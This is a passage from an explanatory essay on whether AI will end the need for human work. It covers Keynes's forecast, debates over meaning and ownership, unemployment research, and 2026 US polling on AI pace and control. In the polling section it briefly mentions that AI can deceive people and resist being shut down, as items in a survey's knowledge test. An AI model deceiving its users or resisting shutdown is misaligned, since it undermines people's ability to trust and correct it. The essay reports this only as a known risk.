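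People's wants also kept growing. Food fell from 25.7% of American consumer spending in 1930 to 13.7% in 2000, much as Keynes would have expected. But medical care rose from 3.4% to 15.2%, according to Axel Leijonhufvud's essay in the same book. The wish to live longer is an absolute need by Keynes's definition, because it doesn't depend on what other people have. Yet people show little sign of ever feeling they have satisfied it.

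Robert Frank adds that relative wants involve much more than snobbery. He describes an acquaintance who bought a Lexus for its quiet engine and didn't care what his neighbours drove. The man's old car would have astonished anyone in 1935, but people judge quality by comparison with what they see around them. Their standards can therefore rise with income even if nobody is trying to outdo others.

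Growing wants probably explain why no country has reached a fifteen-hour week, but not why the French cut their hours so much more than Americans did, since the French also want good cars and long lives. Inequality may be part of the answer. Freeman argues that a wide gap between success and failure gives people more reason to work longer, and notes that rich countries with more inequality tend to have longer hours. Well-paid people used to work less than others, but this has changed. In 1974, highly educated British men did 320 minutes of paid work a day and the least educated did 356. By 2014 the figures were 332 and 318, according to the time diaries that Crafts used.

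Institutions also affect working hours. Edward Prescott attributes Europe's shorter hours to taxes on labour, while Olivier Blanchard thinks Europeans chose more time off. Bargaining power can also change hours in either direction. The German union IG Metall had won a 29-hour week at Volkswagen, but in 2006 it accepted 33 to 34 hours without extra pay so that the company would keep production in Germany. Crafts points to pensions, since people who expect a long retirement have to save for it while they work.

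The last common explanation is that people like working. Freeman points out that 40 to 60% of American workers have dated someone from their office, and Edmund Phelps argues that people need new problems to solve. Enjoyment of work is a good reason to doubt that most people would choose not to work at all, which Keynes also doubted. It explains a full working week less well because, as Freeman concedes, people may enjoy their first hours at work even without pay, but by the time they stop, they would rather have the free time.

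### Who would run and own the machines

Keynes didn't say who would own the machines. Robert Solow, another of Pecchi and Piga's contributors, calls Keynes's lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw". Like Restrepo, Solow saw a danger that most income would go to the owners of the machines. He wanted everyone to own some capital. Keynes also hoped that economics would become a matter for specialists, "like dentistry". Patients can choose another dentist, but Keynes didn't explain how the public would overrule its economists.

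Other writers had clearer answers on ownership. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian wakes up in the year 2000 to find that the nation owns all industry. Citizens serve in an "industrial army" from age 21 to 45, running the machines under officers they didn't elect, and everyone receives an equal income. Although the workers jointly own industry, only men outside the army, most of them retired, vote for the president who commands it, because Bellamy thought letting serving workers vote would ruin discipline.

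Oscar Wilde also wanted common ownership, but with far less discipline. In "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891), he imagined a machine that does the work of 500 men, making its one owner rich while the 500 go hungry. He argued that everyone would benefit if the machine were owned in common. Machines would do all the dull work, and the state would use them to make useful things while individuals made beautiful ones. Wilde insisted that the state should not govern, but he hardly considered who would manage its factories.

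Bertrand Russell's "In Praise of Idleness" (1932) is closer to Keynes. Russell imagined an invention that lets the workers in a pin factory make twice as many pins. The world doesn't need more pins, so the sensible response would be to cut everyone's hours from eight to four. Instead, half the workers lose their jobs and the rest still work eight hours. In Russell's plan, workers would still run the machines. In the essay he doesn't settle who should own them, but he reprinted it in a book where he also argued for socialism.

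In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within decades, and feared "a society of laborers without labor". By labour she meant the endless work of staying alive, as distinct from making lasting things and from acting with others in public, as people do in politics. She thought modern societies had come to treat almost everything as labour, so people freed from it would no longer know what else was worth doing. Her worry bears more directly on who decides than Keynes's worry that people would be bored, because politics was among the things she thought they had forgotten how to value. She offered no plan for running or owning the machines.

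The most detailed plan for public control came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of more than thirty activists, scholars and others, including the chemist Linus Pauling. In a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, the committee warned that "cybernation", the combination of computers and automated machines, was breaking the link between jobs and income. It wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right. Planning bodies "under democratic control" would direct economic life, and the government would use licences to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. The committee didn't propose taking the machines from their private owners.

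The United States never adopted the plan, and the emergency didn't arrive. When the committee wrote, unemployment was around 5.5%, and its members thought private companies had almost stopped creating jobs outside services. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, partly because of a tax cut and the Vietnam War.

### How far the record applies to AI

This history supports some of what the AI developers claim. Keynes correctly predicted great wealth while writing during a depression, so a forecast can sound extravagant and still be right. Altman's belief that people will find new things to do and want also fits the past century well. There is less support for Hassabis's hope that radical abundance will make people less selfish, since the British became five times richer and still wanted to have more than their neighbours.

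Keynes's forecast needed growth of only about 2% a year, so it is not evidence that AI can fit a century of progress into a decade, or that people could adjust if it did. Keynes feared a general "nervous breakdown" even though he expected the change to be gradual.

The precedent fails on a more basic point, because employers still needed people throughout the period. When machines took over work on farms and in factories, there were other jobs that only people could do. This kept wages rising and gave workers the means to win holidays and pensions. Amodei expects AI to do the new jobs as well. Two signatories of the 1964 memorandum, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, had already argued in a footnote that machines "rather than men" would fill new openings for conventional work.

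Theobald, Boggs and others who predicted the end of work were wrong. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to think that Amodei is wrong, because the earlier predictions failed when machines couldn't do the new jobs that emerged, and AI might be able to. Evidence about what AI can do, and whether employers still hire people, will be a better guide to whether he is right than the record of earlier forecasters.

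If Amodei is right, the reasons people kept working would also change. People would lose no income by taking an hour off if nobody would pay for their work, so they would have leisure whether or not they wanted it. Their wants would probably keep growing, but they couldn't work longer hours to pay for them. The Gulf states might then be a better guide than Britain or the United States. Their citizens can work short days because they share in the oil revenue. Becker and Rayo note that the immigrants who work beside them do not share in it.

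## Meaning when one's work is not needed

If nobody would pay for their work, people would have to find meaning in something else. Amodei and Altman both expect them to manage it, and their arguments are similar enough to set out as one:

- Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and they don't mind.
- Meaning comes mainly from relationships, and from projects and play that people choose for their own sake.
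- People can have all of these even if AI does everything better.
- So AI that does everything better takes no meaning away.

In 2024 Amodei argued that people could find meaning even if their work were not needed. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, and doesn't mind that someone else can bike up a mountain much faster. He thinks people could still spend years on something very difficult, as they do now when they found a company or try to become Hollywood actors. He also suggested that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. In January 2026 he added that society must "break the link between the generation of economic value and self-worth", and might handle this badly. By June he was "very optimistic". He pointed out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountaineering, and that others revere them for it, although machines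 can do all three better.

Altman thinks people will find new jobs that feel important because they care about one another and not much about machines. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that when the comedian Theo Von told him work gives people purpose, Altman answered that they would find a way "to feel like the main characters". But people can feel that way without deciding anything that happens. *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he predicted people would be much busier than they expected after superintelligence, and would complain about it but "secretly" be happy.

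### Being the best, being needed and being in charge

A small-town dentist is not the best in the world, but she probably doesn't mind, partly because her patients would be in pain without her. The world's best dentist can treat only a few people a day, so everyone else needs dentists who are merely good. An AI dentist could treat the whole town. Her rank among dentists would hardly change, but her patients would no longer need her. If she ran her own practice, she would also lose the power to decide whom to treat and what to charge.

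The developers are right that most people can live happily without being the best, but everyone who shows this today lives in a world that still needs people who aren't the best. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that people can "today" still contribute through comparative advantage and may get meaning from the value they produce. He replies that people also enjoy activities with no economic value, which is true, but someone who plays video games after work may feel differently about playing them instead of working.

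Altman at least tries to explain how people would still be needed. In 2025 he wrote that they would find "new ways to be useful to each other", a line quoted in *AI's big messaging pivot*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion. The post also describes the economist Alex Imas's forecast that the lasting jobs will be those in which a human is part of the product, such as nursing, teaching and live performance. *AI's big messaging pivot* is sceptical, because some people pay extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid a human driver. Amodei reports that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. If people prefer AI even for bedside manner, Altman can't count on a preference for humans to keep most people useful.

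Altman's claim is much more convincing about friends and family, because nobody wants a better substitute for their daughter. People would therefore still need one another in private life, even if their town, employer and government no longer needed them.

Neither man's argument about meaning covers being in charge, since people could have all of this while AI made every public decision.

### A life of games

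The best philosophical support for the developers comes from Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that if machines did all the productive work, people would spend their lives playing games, and that this would be the ideal existence. He defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but agrees to hit it with a club from hundreds of yards away. The definition also covers climbing a mountain that has a road to the top.

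*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) gives three reasons to want a life without paid work. People could master a craft for its own sake, without customers or employers who want it done faster and cheaper. They would have more time for what Arendt called action, which includes politics. And idleness could make them freer, because they would no longer have to please anyone for money. Danaher responds to the objection that idleness is selfish by arguing that refusing to work looks selfish only as long as other people have to do the work instead.

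Danaher concedes more than the developers do. He thinks automation good enough to end most work would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people a strong sense of purpose. Games, which today mostly provide a rest from these activities, would have to replace them.

Danaher also thinks people may have a duty to let machines take over. If self-driving cars are safer, he argues, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could become true of many other activities. This argument would imply that people should stop voting once AI chose better policies. Danaher doesn't propose that, and Berlin's point that people disagree about ends is a good reason to resist it. Anyone who accepts Danaher's argument needs an exception for government, or people will lose control of public life because machines are better at running it.

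Suits himself had doubts. At the end of his book, the main character imagines people learning that their whole lives have been games and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living. They then persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by machines.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, examines a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He asks what purpose people would have if they never needed to make an effort, even in their free time. Nobody would have to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. He even doubts that parents would have a good reason to raise their own children if a robot could do it with endless patience.

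One of Bostrom's answers is that some purposes depend on who carries them out. If a woman wants her brother to write a song for her wedding, a better song by an AI is no substitute. Traditions and promises can work the same way. This seems right, and it answers part of his worry about parents, because a child may want her father to read the story even if he reads it badly. But these purposes exist between people who already matter to each other, so someone with no close family or friends would have few of them.

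### Whether meaning requires a contribution

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that meaning comes from actively engaging with something that one loves and that is also worth loving. Copying out *War and Peace* by hand would not be meaningful, however much the copyist enjoyed it. A medieval monk's copying was valuable because there would have been fewer books without it. The printing press took away much of that value, even for people who still loved copying. On Wolf's view, AI could do the same to other activities. But she doesn't require a person to be useful. Art and philosophy can also be worth loving, so her theory leaves room for much of what Amodei describes.

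Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, answers Amodei and Altman by name. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he admits to "fits of dread" about losing his purpose, discovering things. He now thinks that being first doesn't matter in itself. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still have saved many lives. But Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs makes one's life better, and that a world without necessary work would lose that benefit.

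He still believes such a world could be better overall. A person is needed only when somebody else lacks something, and he thinks it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it leaves nobody to rescue. A good nurse should welcome a cure that puts her out of work. He expects people to grieve anyway, as they do for the dying dialects of the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. The older people there miss the old way of life, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

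Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four things besides pay that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A lonely gravedigger contributes to society but has little community, and a banker can have every good on the list except social contribution. They think that a basic income or much shorter hours would make it less important to find these goods in a paid job, because people could find them elsewhere. A good amateur choir, for example, offers excellence, community and recognition.

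Contribution is harder to replace, because it depends on other people's needs. A volunteer at a food bank, for example, helps only if somebody is short of food. The philosophy paper *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating contribution. It argues that many people want part of their lives to be about the good of others, and would not otherwise want to find goods such as self-realisation in work. Recognition may depend on contribution too. The political philosopher Michael Sandel uses the term "contributive justice" for valuing people's part in society, and in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* he attributes much of today's populist anger to its absence. If he is right, a generous income alone would not make people feel valued.

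### What happens when people lose their jobs

In 1929 the textile mill in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, began to close. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, about three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The researchers visited homes, collected time diaries and secretly timed people walking down the main street. Their 1933 book describes people who had unlimited free time but did less with it. Villagers borrowed about half as many library books as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Women, who still had households to run, walked faster. People also took less part in public decisions, although they had more time for them. They read fewer political newspapers and dropped out of political organisations.

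Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, contacts outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. But the villagers of Marienthal were also desperately poor. Families the researchers called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while those they called "apathetic" had 19. The study therefore can't separate the damage done by losing work from the damage done by losing money.

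Later studies separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing its income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men through the 1980s and compared each man's satisfaction with life when he had a job and when he didn't. Unemployment made men much less satisfied, and the loss of income explained only a small part of this. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel (2011) argued that such studies underestimate the role of money, because losing a job can also reduce what someone expects to earn for years. When they accounted for this, the estimated non-financial harm of unemployment was smaller but still large.

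An experiment in camps in Bangladesh provides more direct evidence. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups, which received paid work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. But these refugees had very little else to do, so the result may not apply to people with money, freedom of movement and a choice of hobbies.

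All this evidence comes from societies that expect adults to work, and some of the harm comes from that expectation. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, suffered less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they retired, although their daily lives probably changed little, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. The unemployed probably felt better because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If AI put everyone out of work at once, people might feel more like pensioners than like the men of Marienthal. These studies are good evidence for Amodei's belief that society can separate self-worth from economic value.

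*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) describes how governments could just replace people's income, or also protect jobs if they think nothing else provides the same meaning. Austria tested the second policy in Marienthal in 2020 by offering a guaranteed job to everyone who had been out of work for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained status, social contact and a sense of shared purpose as well as income. The scheme might work less well if AI could do the same jobs better and at almost no cost, because participants would know that the government had created the work for their benefit, and some would feel like Suits's house-builders.

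### Retirement

The evidence from retirement is more encouraging. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) studied 8,113 older Americans and found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. They estimated this effect using the ages at which Social Security gives people a reason to retire, because poor health can both force people to retire and make life feel pointless, which would distort a simple comparison of retired people with workers. Philosophers and chief executives tend to have unusually interesting jobs, so they may overestimate how much other people's sense of purpose depends on work.

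The Financial Times' *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* adds that in many wealthy countries older people report being happier than any other age group. But pensioners can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest. Many also look after grandchildren or sick relatives, so others still need them. A 25-year-old who has never had a job would have no such past, and retirement studies can't show how that person would feel after 40 years without work.

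### Chess and Go

Chess supports the developers' claim about superiority very well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and 25 years later the website Chess.com passed 100 million members. That figure counts accounts, not active players, and many joined because of the pandemic and a popular television series, but the superiority of machines clearly hasn't stopped people from playing.

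Professional Go players have even improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong AI to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after AI surpassed people in 2016, and players also tried more new ideas.

Lee Sedol was one of the greatest Go players in history when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat him in 2016. He retired three years later because, as Lederman quotes him, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". His reaction suggests that AI may hurt people at the top of a field more than those in the middle. It doesn't contradict the developers' first premise, which is about the great majority of people, who were never the best.

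Arithmetic is a better test than chess of what happens when machines take over useful work, because nobody ever needed chess moves. Lederman describes William Shanks, a Victorian who calculated π by hand to 707 digits, of which the last 180 or so were wrong. Shanks then spent years on a table of reciprocals that a machine could produce in a day by the 1940s. Hardly anyone now does such calculations for pleasure. Other useful skills, such as sailing and blacksmithing, have survived as hobbies, so people can keep practising a skill that is no longer needed if they enjoy it.

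### People whose work AI has taken over

There is still little research on AI at work, and its most striking result is unreliable. A 2024 paper reported that 82% of scientists at a materials company were less satisfied with their work after AI took over generating ideas. In May 2025, MIT, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people did tasks such as brainstorming or writing a performance review. Those who used AI for one task did it better, but then found the next task, which they did without AI, more boring and less motivating. The tasks were short and didn't matter to the participants, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would affect people over a career.

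Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) studied German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found little sign that those in occupations more exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their lives. Workers who themselves reported using AI a lot were slightly less satisfied. Both results are about the weaker AI that existed before ChatGPT.

Two smaller studies show that the effect of AI taking over tasks depends heavily on what people liked about their work. Big Think describes a 2021 study of German bank consultants after AI took over their main task, handling loan applications. Experienced consultants spent less time on loans and concentrated on services where their expertise still mattered, while beginners could do the job better than before. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of its own staff, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. Some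 missed writing code themselves, while others realised that they had mainly cared about what the code could do. People who enjoy the process may lose more than people who want the result. That may also be why so many of the young mathematicians surveyed in 2026 disliked using AI.

Everyone in these studies still had a job or a place at a university, so the studies can show how people feel when AI takes over part of their work, but not how they would feel if nobody needed any of it.

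### Having a say

Some evidence suggests that control matters separately from being useful. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment on two floors of an American nursing home. On one floor, the manager encouraged residents to make their own decisions and gave each a plant to look after. On the other, he told residents that the staff were there to make them happy, and the nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the first group had improved, against 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second, though a later correction weakened the statistical evidence for this difference.

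The study was small, and the residents on the first floor had a plant to care for as well as decisions to make. A similar experiment by Richard Schulz, published the same year, gave a more complicated result. Students visited 40 residents of a retirement home under different arrangements. Residents who chose when the visits took place did better than those whose visitors came at random, but residents who had no choice and simply knew when to expect visitors seemed to benefit just as much. After the study ended and the visits stopped, both groups that had benefited declined steeply.

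## What the public says it wants

AI companies have rarely asked the public what it wants, but pollsters have, especially in the United States. Their polls suggest that most Americans would welcome the cures and abundance that developers promise, but want AI to advance more slowly and don't trust the people in charge of it.

### Pace and danger

In late September 2026, AP-NORC polled 2,140 US adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting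 innovation.

The result doesn't depend much on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February question that also let people say they weren't sure. About 16% did, but 63% still chose "too quickly" and 2% chose "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May and somewhat fewer on a similar question three weeks later.

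Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked US adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny could still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so the 38% is probably the better measure of serious fear. More people worried mainly about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

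Quinnipiac also asked what US companies should do and gave four options. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

Competition with China, the usual argument against slowing down, persuades few people. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Voters may underestimate the harm of falling behind, but developers can't claim that the public wants them to race.

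### Five surveys of the general mood

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of US adults, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly biased. The table adds figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and Gallup figures from Semafor.

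| Survey | 2026 dates and sample | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 22–28; 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23; 1,397 | Harm or good in one's own daily life | 55% | 34% |
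| Annenberg | Two waves, February–July; about 1,300 each | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

Quinnipiac's share of positive answers is almost four times Pew's, mainly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of its respondents chose. A campaigner could honestly quote one figure or the other to give very different impressions of public opinion. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

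### Other countries

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos interviews people online, and its respondents in poorer countries tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the general population, so the survey may overstate enthusiasm there.

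*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Unfamiliarity with AI therefore doesn't seem to explain Western nervousness. People in poorer countries may expect to gain more from AI, since an AI doctor is most useful where there are no human doctors. If so, a slowdown that most Americans want could delay benefits that many Indonesians want, and neither group can vote in the other's country.

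### Whether to build superintelligence

The most detailed survey on this question is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In September and October 2025, 2,000 US adults read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks, and a summary of the argument over whether to build it. About 64% thought that developers should never build it (30%) or should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. 16% wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

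In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed law that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. But the question combined the two policies, so voters could not support the pause without the ban. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a majority wants a permanent ban.

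Hostility to AI in general is also weaker. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible.

The most common view in these polls, that developers should first prove superintelligence safe, closely resembles the second principle that Altman and Brockman published in November. The public and OpenAI may still disagree about who should judge the proof. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop such AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies in fourth place.

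### Support for the goals, distrust of those in charge

The developers' goals were popular in the same survey. Asked about AI as good as human experts, 83% of people considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 66% said the same of addressing climate change. Asked about superhuman AI, 66% considered creating abundance and ending scarcity a good reason to develop it, but 65% considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to. At least 31% must therefore have accepted both reasons. They want what Hassabis calls radical abundance, but they fear receiving its benefits while losing the power to make decisions.

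People also have mixed views of the companies' motives. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults what AI companies were trying to encourage. About 71% said scientific and medical advances, 78% said more power for the companies themselves, and 78% said replacing workers. Many people evidently believe the companies want both scientific advances and more power.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Trust in government isn't much higher. CBS found that 67% doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, and AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that Americans expect AI to benefit high earners and technology companies and to put low-paid workers at risk.

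AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's benefits, but the two groups largely agree about wanting more control over it. In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. About 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

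### Where people would let AI decide

CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,500 American adults. Respondents were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving taxis.

Better performance may not change this. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than people. About 81% wanted AI and a human together, and only 3% wanted AI alone. Mowshowitz argues that doctors may already make results worse when they overrule AI. If he is right, most respondents either would accept a less accurate diagnosis to keep a human involved or don't believe the human would make it worse.

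People sometimes reach a different view when they have time to think. In 2019 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in England, with 18 people in each. Over several days, the jurors heard evidence and compared AI systems that couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, most preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They accepted unexplained decisions when everyone wanted the same outcome, but were warier when a decision could be unfair to someone. By the jurors' standard, Amodei's proposed AI adviser for judges would have to explain its advice as well as be accurate.

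Views on AI in government differ sharply between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey, about six in ten Americans thought AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. But in a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by Spain's IE University, 51% of European respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were opposed. Many supporters were probably expressing dissatisfaction with politicians. Even so, the public may not always defend human government, particularly when 39% of Americans trust neither party on AI.

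In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute favours regulation, and few people seem likely to oppose an off switch. The question also leaves out who would control it, which is what the developers and their critics disagree about.

### Work and income

For decades, the General Social Survey, a large American study, has asked people whether they would continue to work if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked. About 7 in 10 usually say they would. This is good evidence that people value work for more than the pay, but weaker evidence of what they would do, since they don't have to act on their answers. The question also assumes that someone would still want to employ them.

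Support for a basic income varies widely by country. In 2019 Gallup and Northeastern University asked about it as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI. About 43% of Americans supported it, compared with 75% of Canadians and 77% of Britons. A year later Pew asked 11,001 Americans about a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, whether or not they work. About 45% were in favour and 54% against. These polls suggest that a basic income would have been easier to introduce in Britain than in the United States, but they were taken before ChatGPT was released, and American opinion may have changed since.

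Alaskans' 1999 vote to protect their oil fund's earnings is better evidence about public ownership than most polls, because they were voting on money they were already receiving. It suggests that voters would strongly defend a public AI fund once it paid them, though it doesn't show that they would vote to create one.

### How far to trust the answers

Many of these questions are about technology that people have never used. Bryson Gillette found that fewer than half of US adults could correctly judge whether AI can already deceive people. Their answers about superintelligence may therefore depend partly on the description the pollster has just read out.

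Greater knowledge of AI goes with more concern by some measures and less by others. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do, 75% thought that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the high scorers were partly people who already knew about the dangers. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI daily, were more open to unrestricted development.

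Public opinion of AI has changed less since 2023 than the technology has. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in 2026. Gallup, by contrast, found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, when the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%.

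Nearly all of this evidence is American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, concentrates on North America and Europe and cautions against applying its findings elsewhere.

### What opinion should count for

Amodei thinks people worry about AI because the risks are real. In his June essay on policy, he called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should" and rejected the view, which he said was popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing". Altman's complaint that the industry has failed to explain how people stay in control is closer to that view, though he also wants people to have that control.

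The polls support Amodei on this point. People distrust AI companies even though 71% already believe that the companies are pursuing scientific and medical advances. Better marketing would help most if people didn't know about these benefits. It can't do much to reassure someone who already believes in them and worries about who will be in charge.

But public concern holds companies accountable only if it can change what they do. A chief executive can read that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, agree with them, and carry on as before. The critics who object that nobody asked for the public's consent could add that a poll is a poor substitute for it, because the pollster chooses the question and nobody has to act on the answer.

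Organised deliberation has had a similar weakness. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. After deliberating, majorities accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users are told they are talking to a chatbot. This is more permissive than Suleyman's position. Meta asked participants how chatbots should behave, and Anthropic similarly asked Americans how they would change Claude, but neither company let participants decide whether to build the next model.

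People who use AI do not necessarily consent to its developers' plans, though developers could argue that they do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, but that most US adults think AI is advancing too quickly. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing job applications and still object to its maker building superintelligence, just as drivers can want stricter rules for car companies. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects AI to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

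Voters had some influence in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

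The election result doesn't show clearly what voters want on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the subject and 21% the Republicans. But Transformer wrote that the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and President Trump could still veto its bills.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

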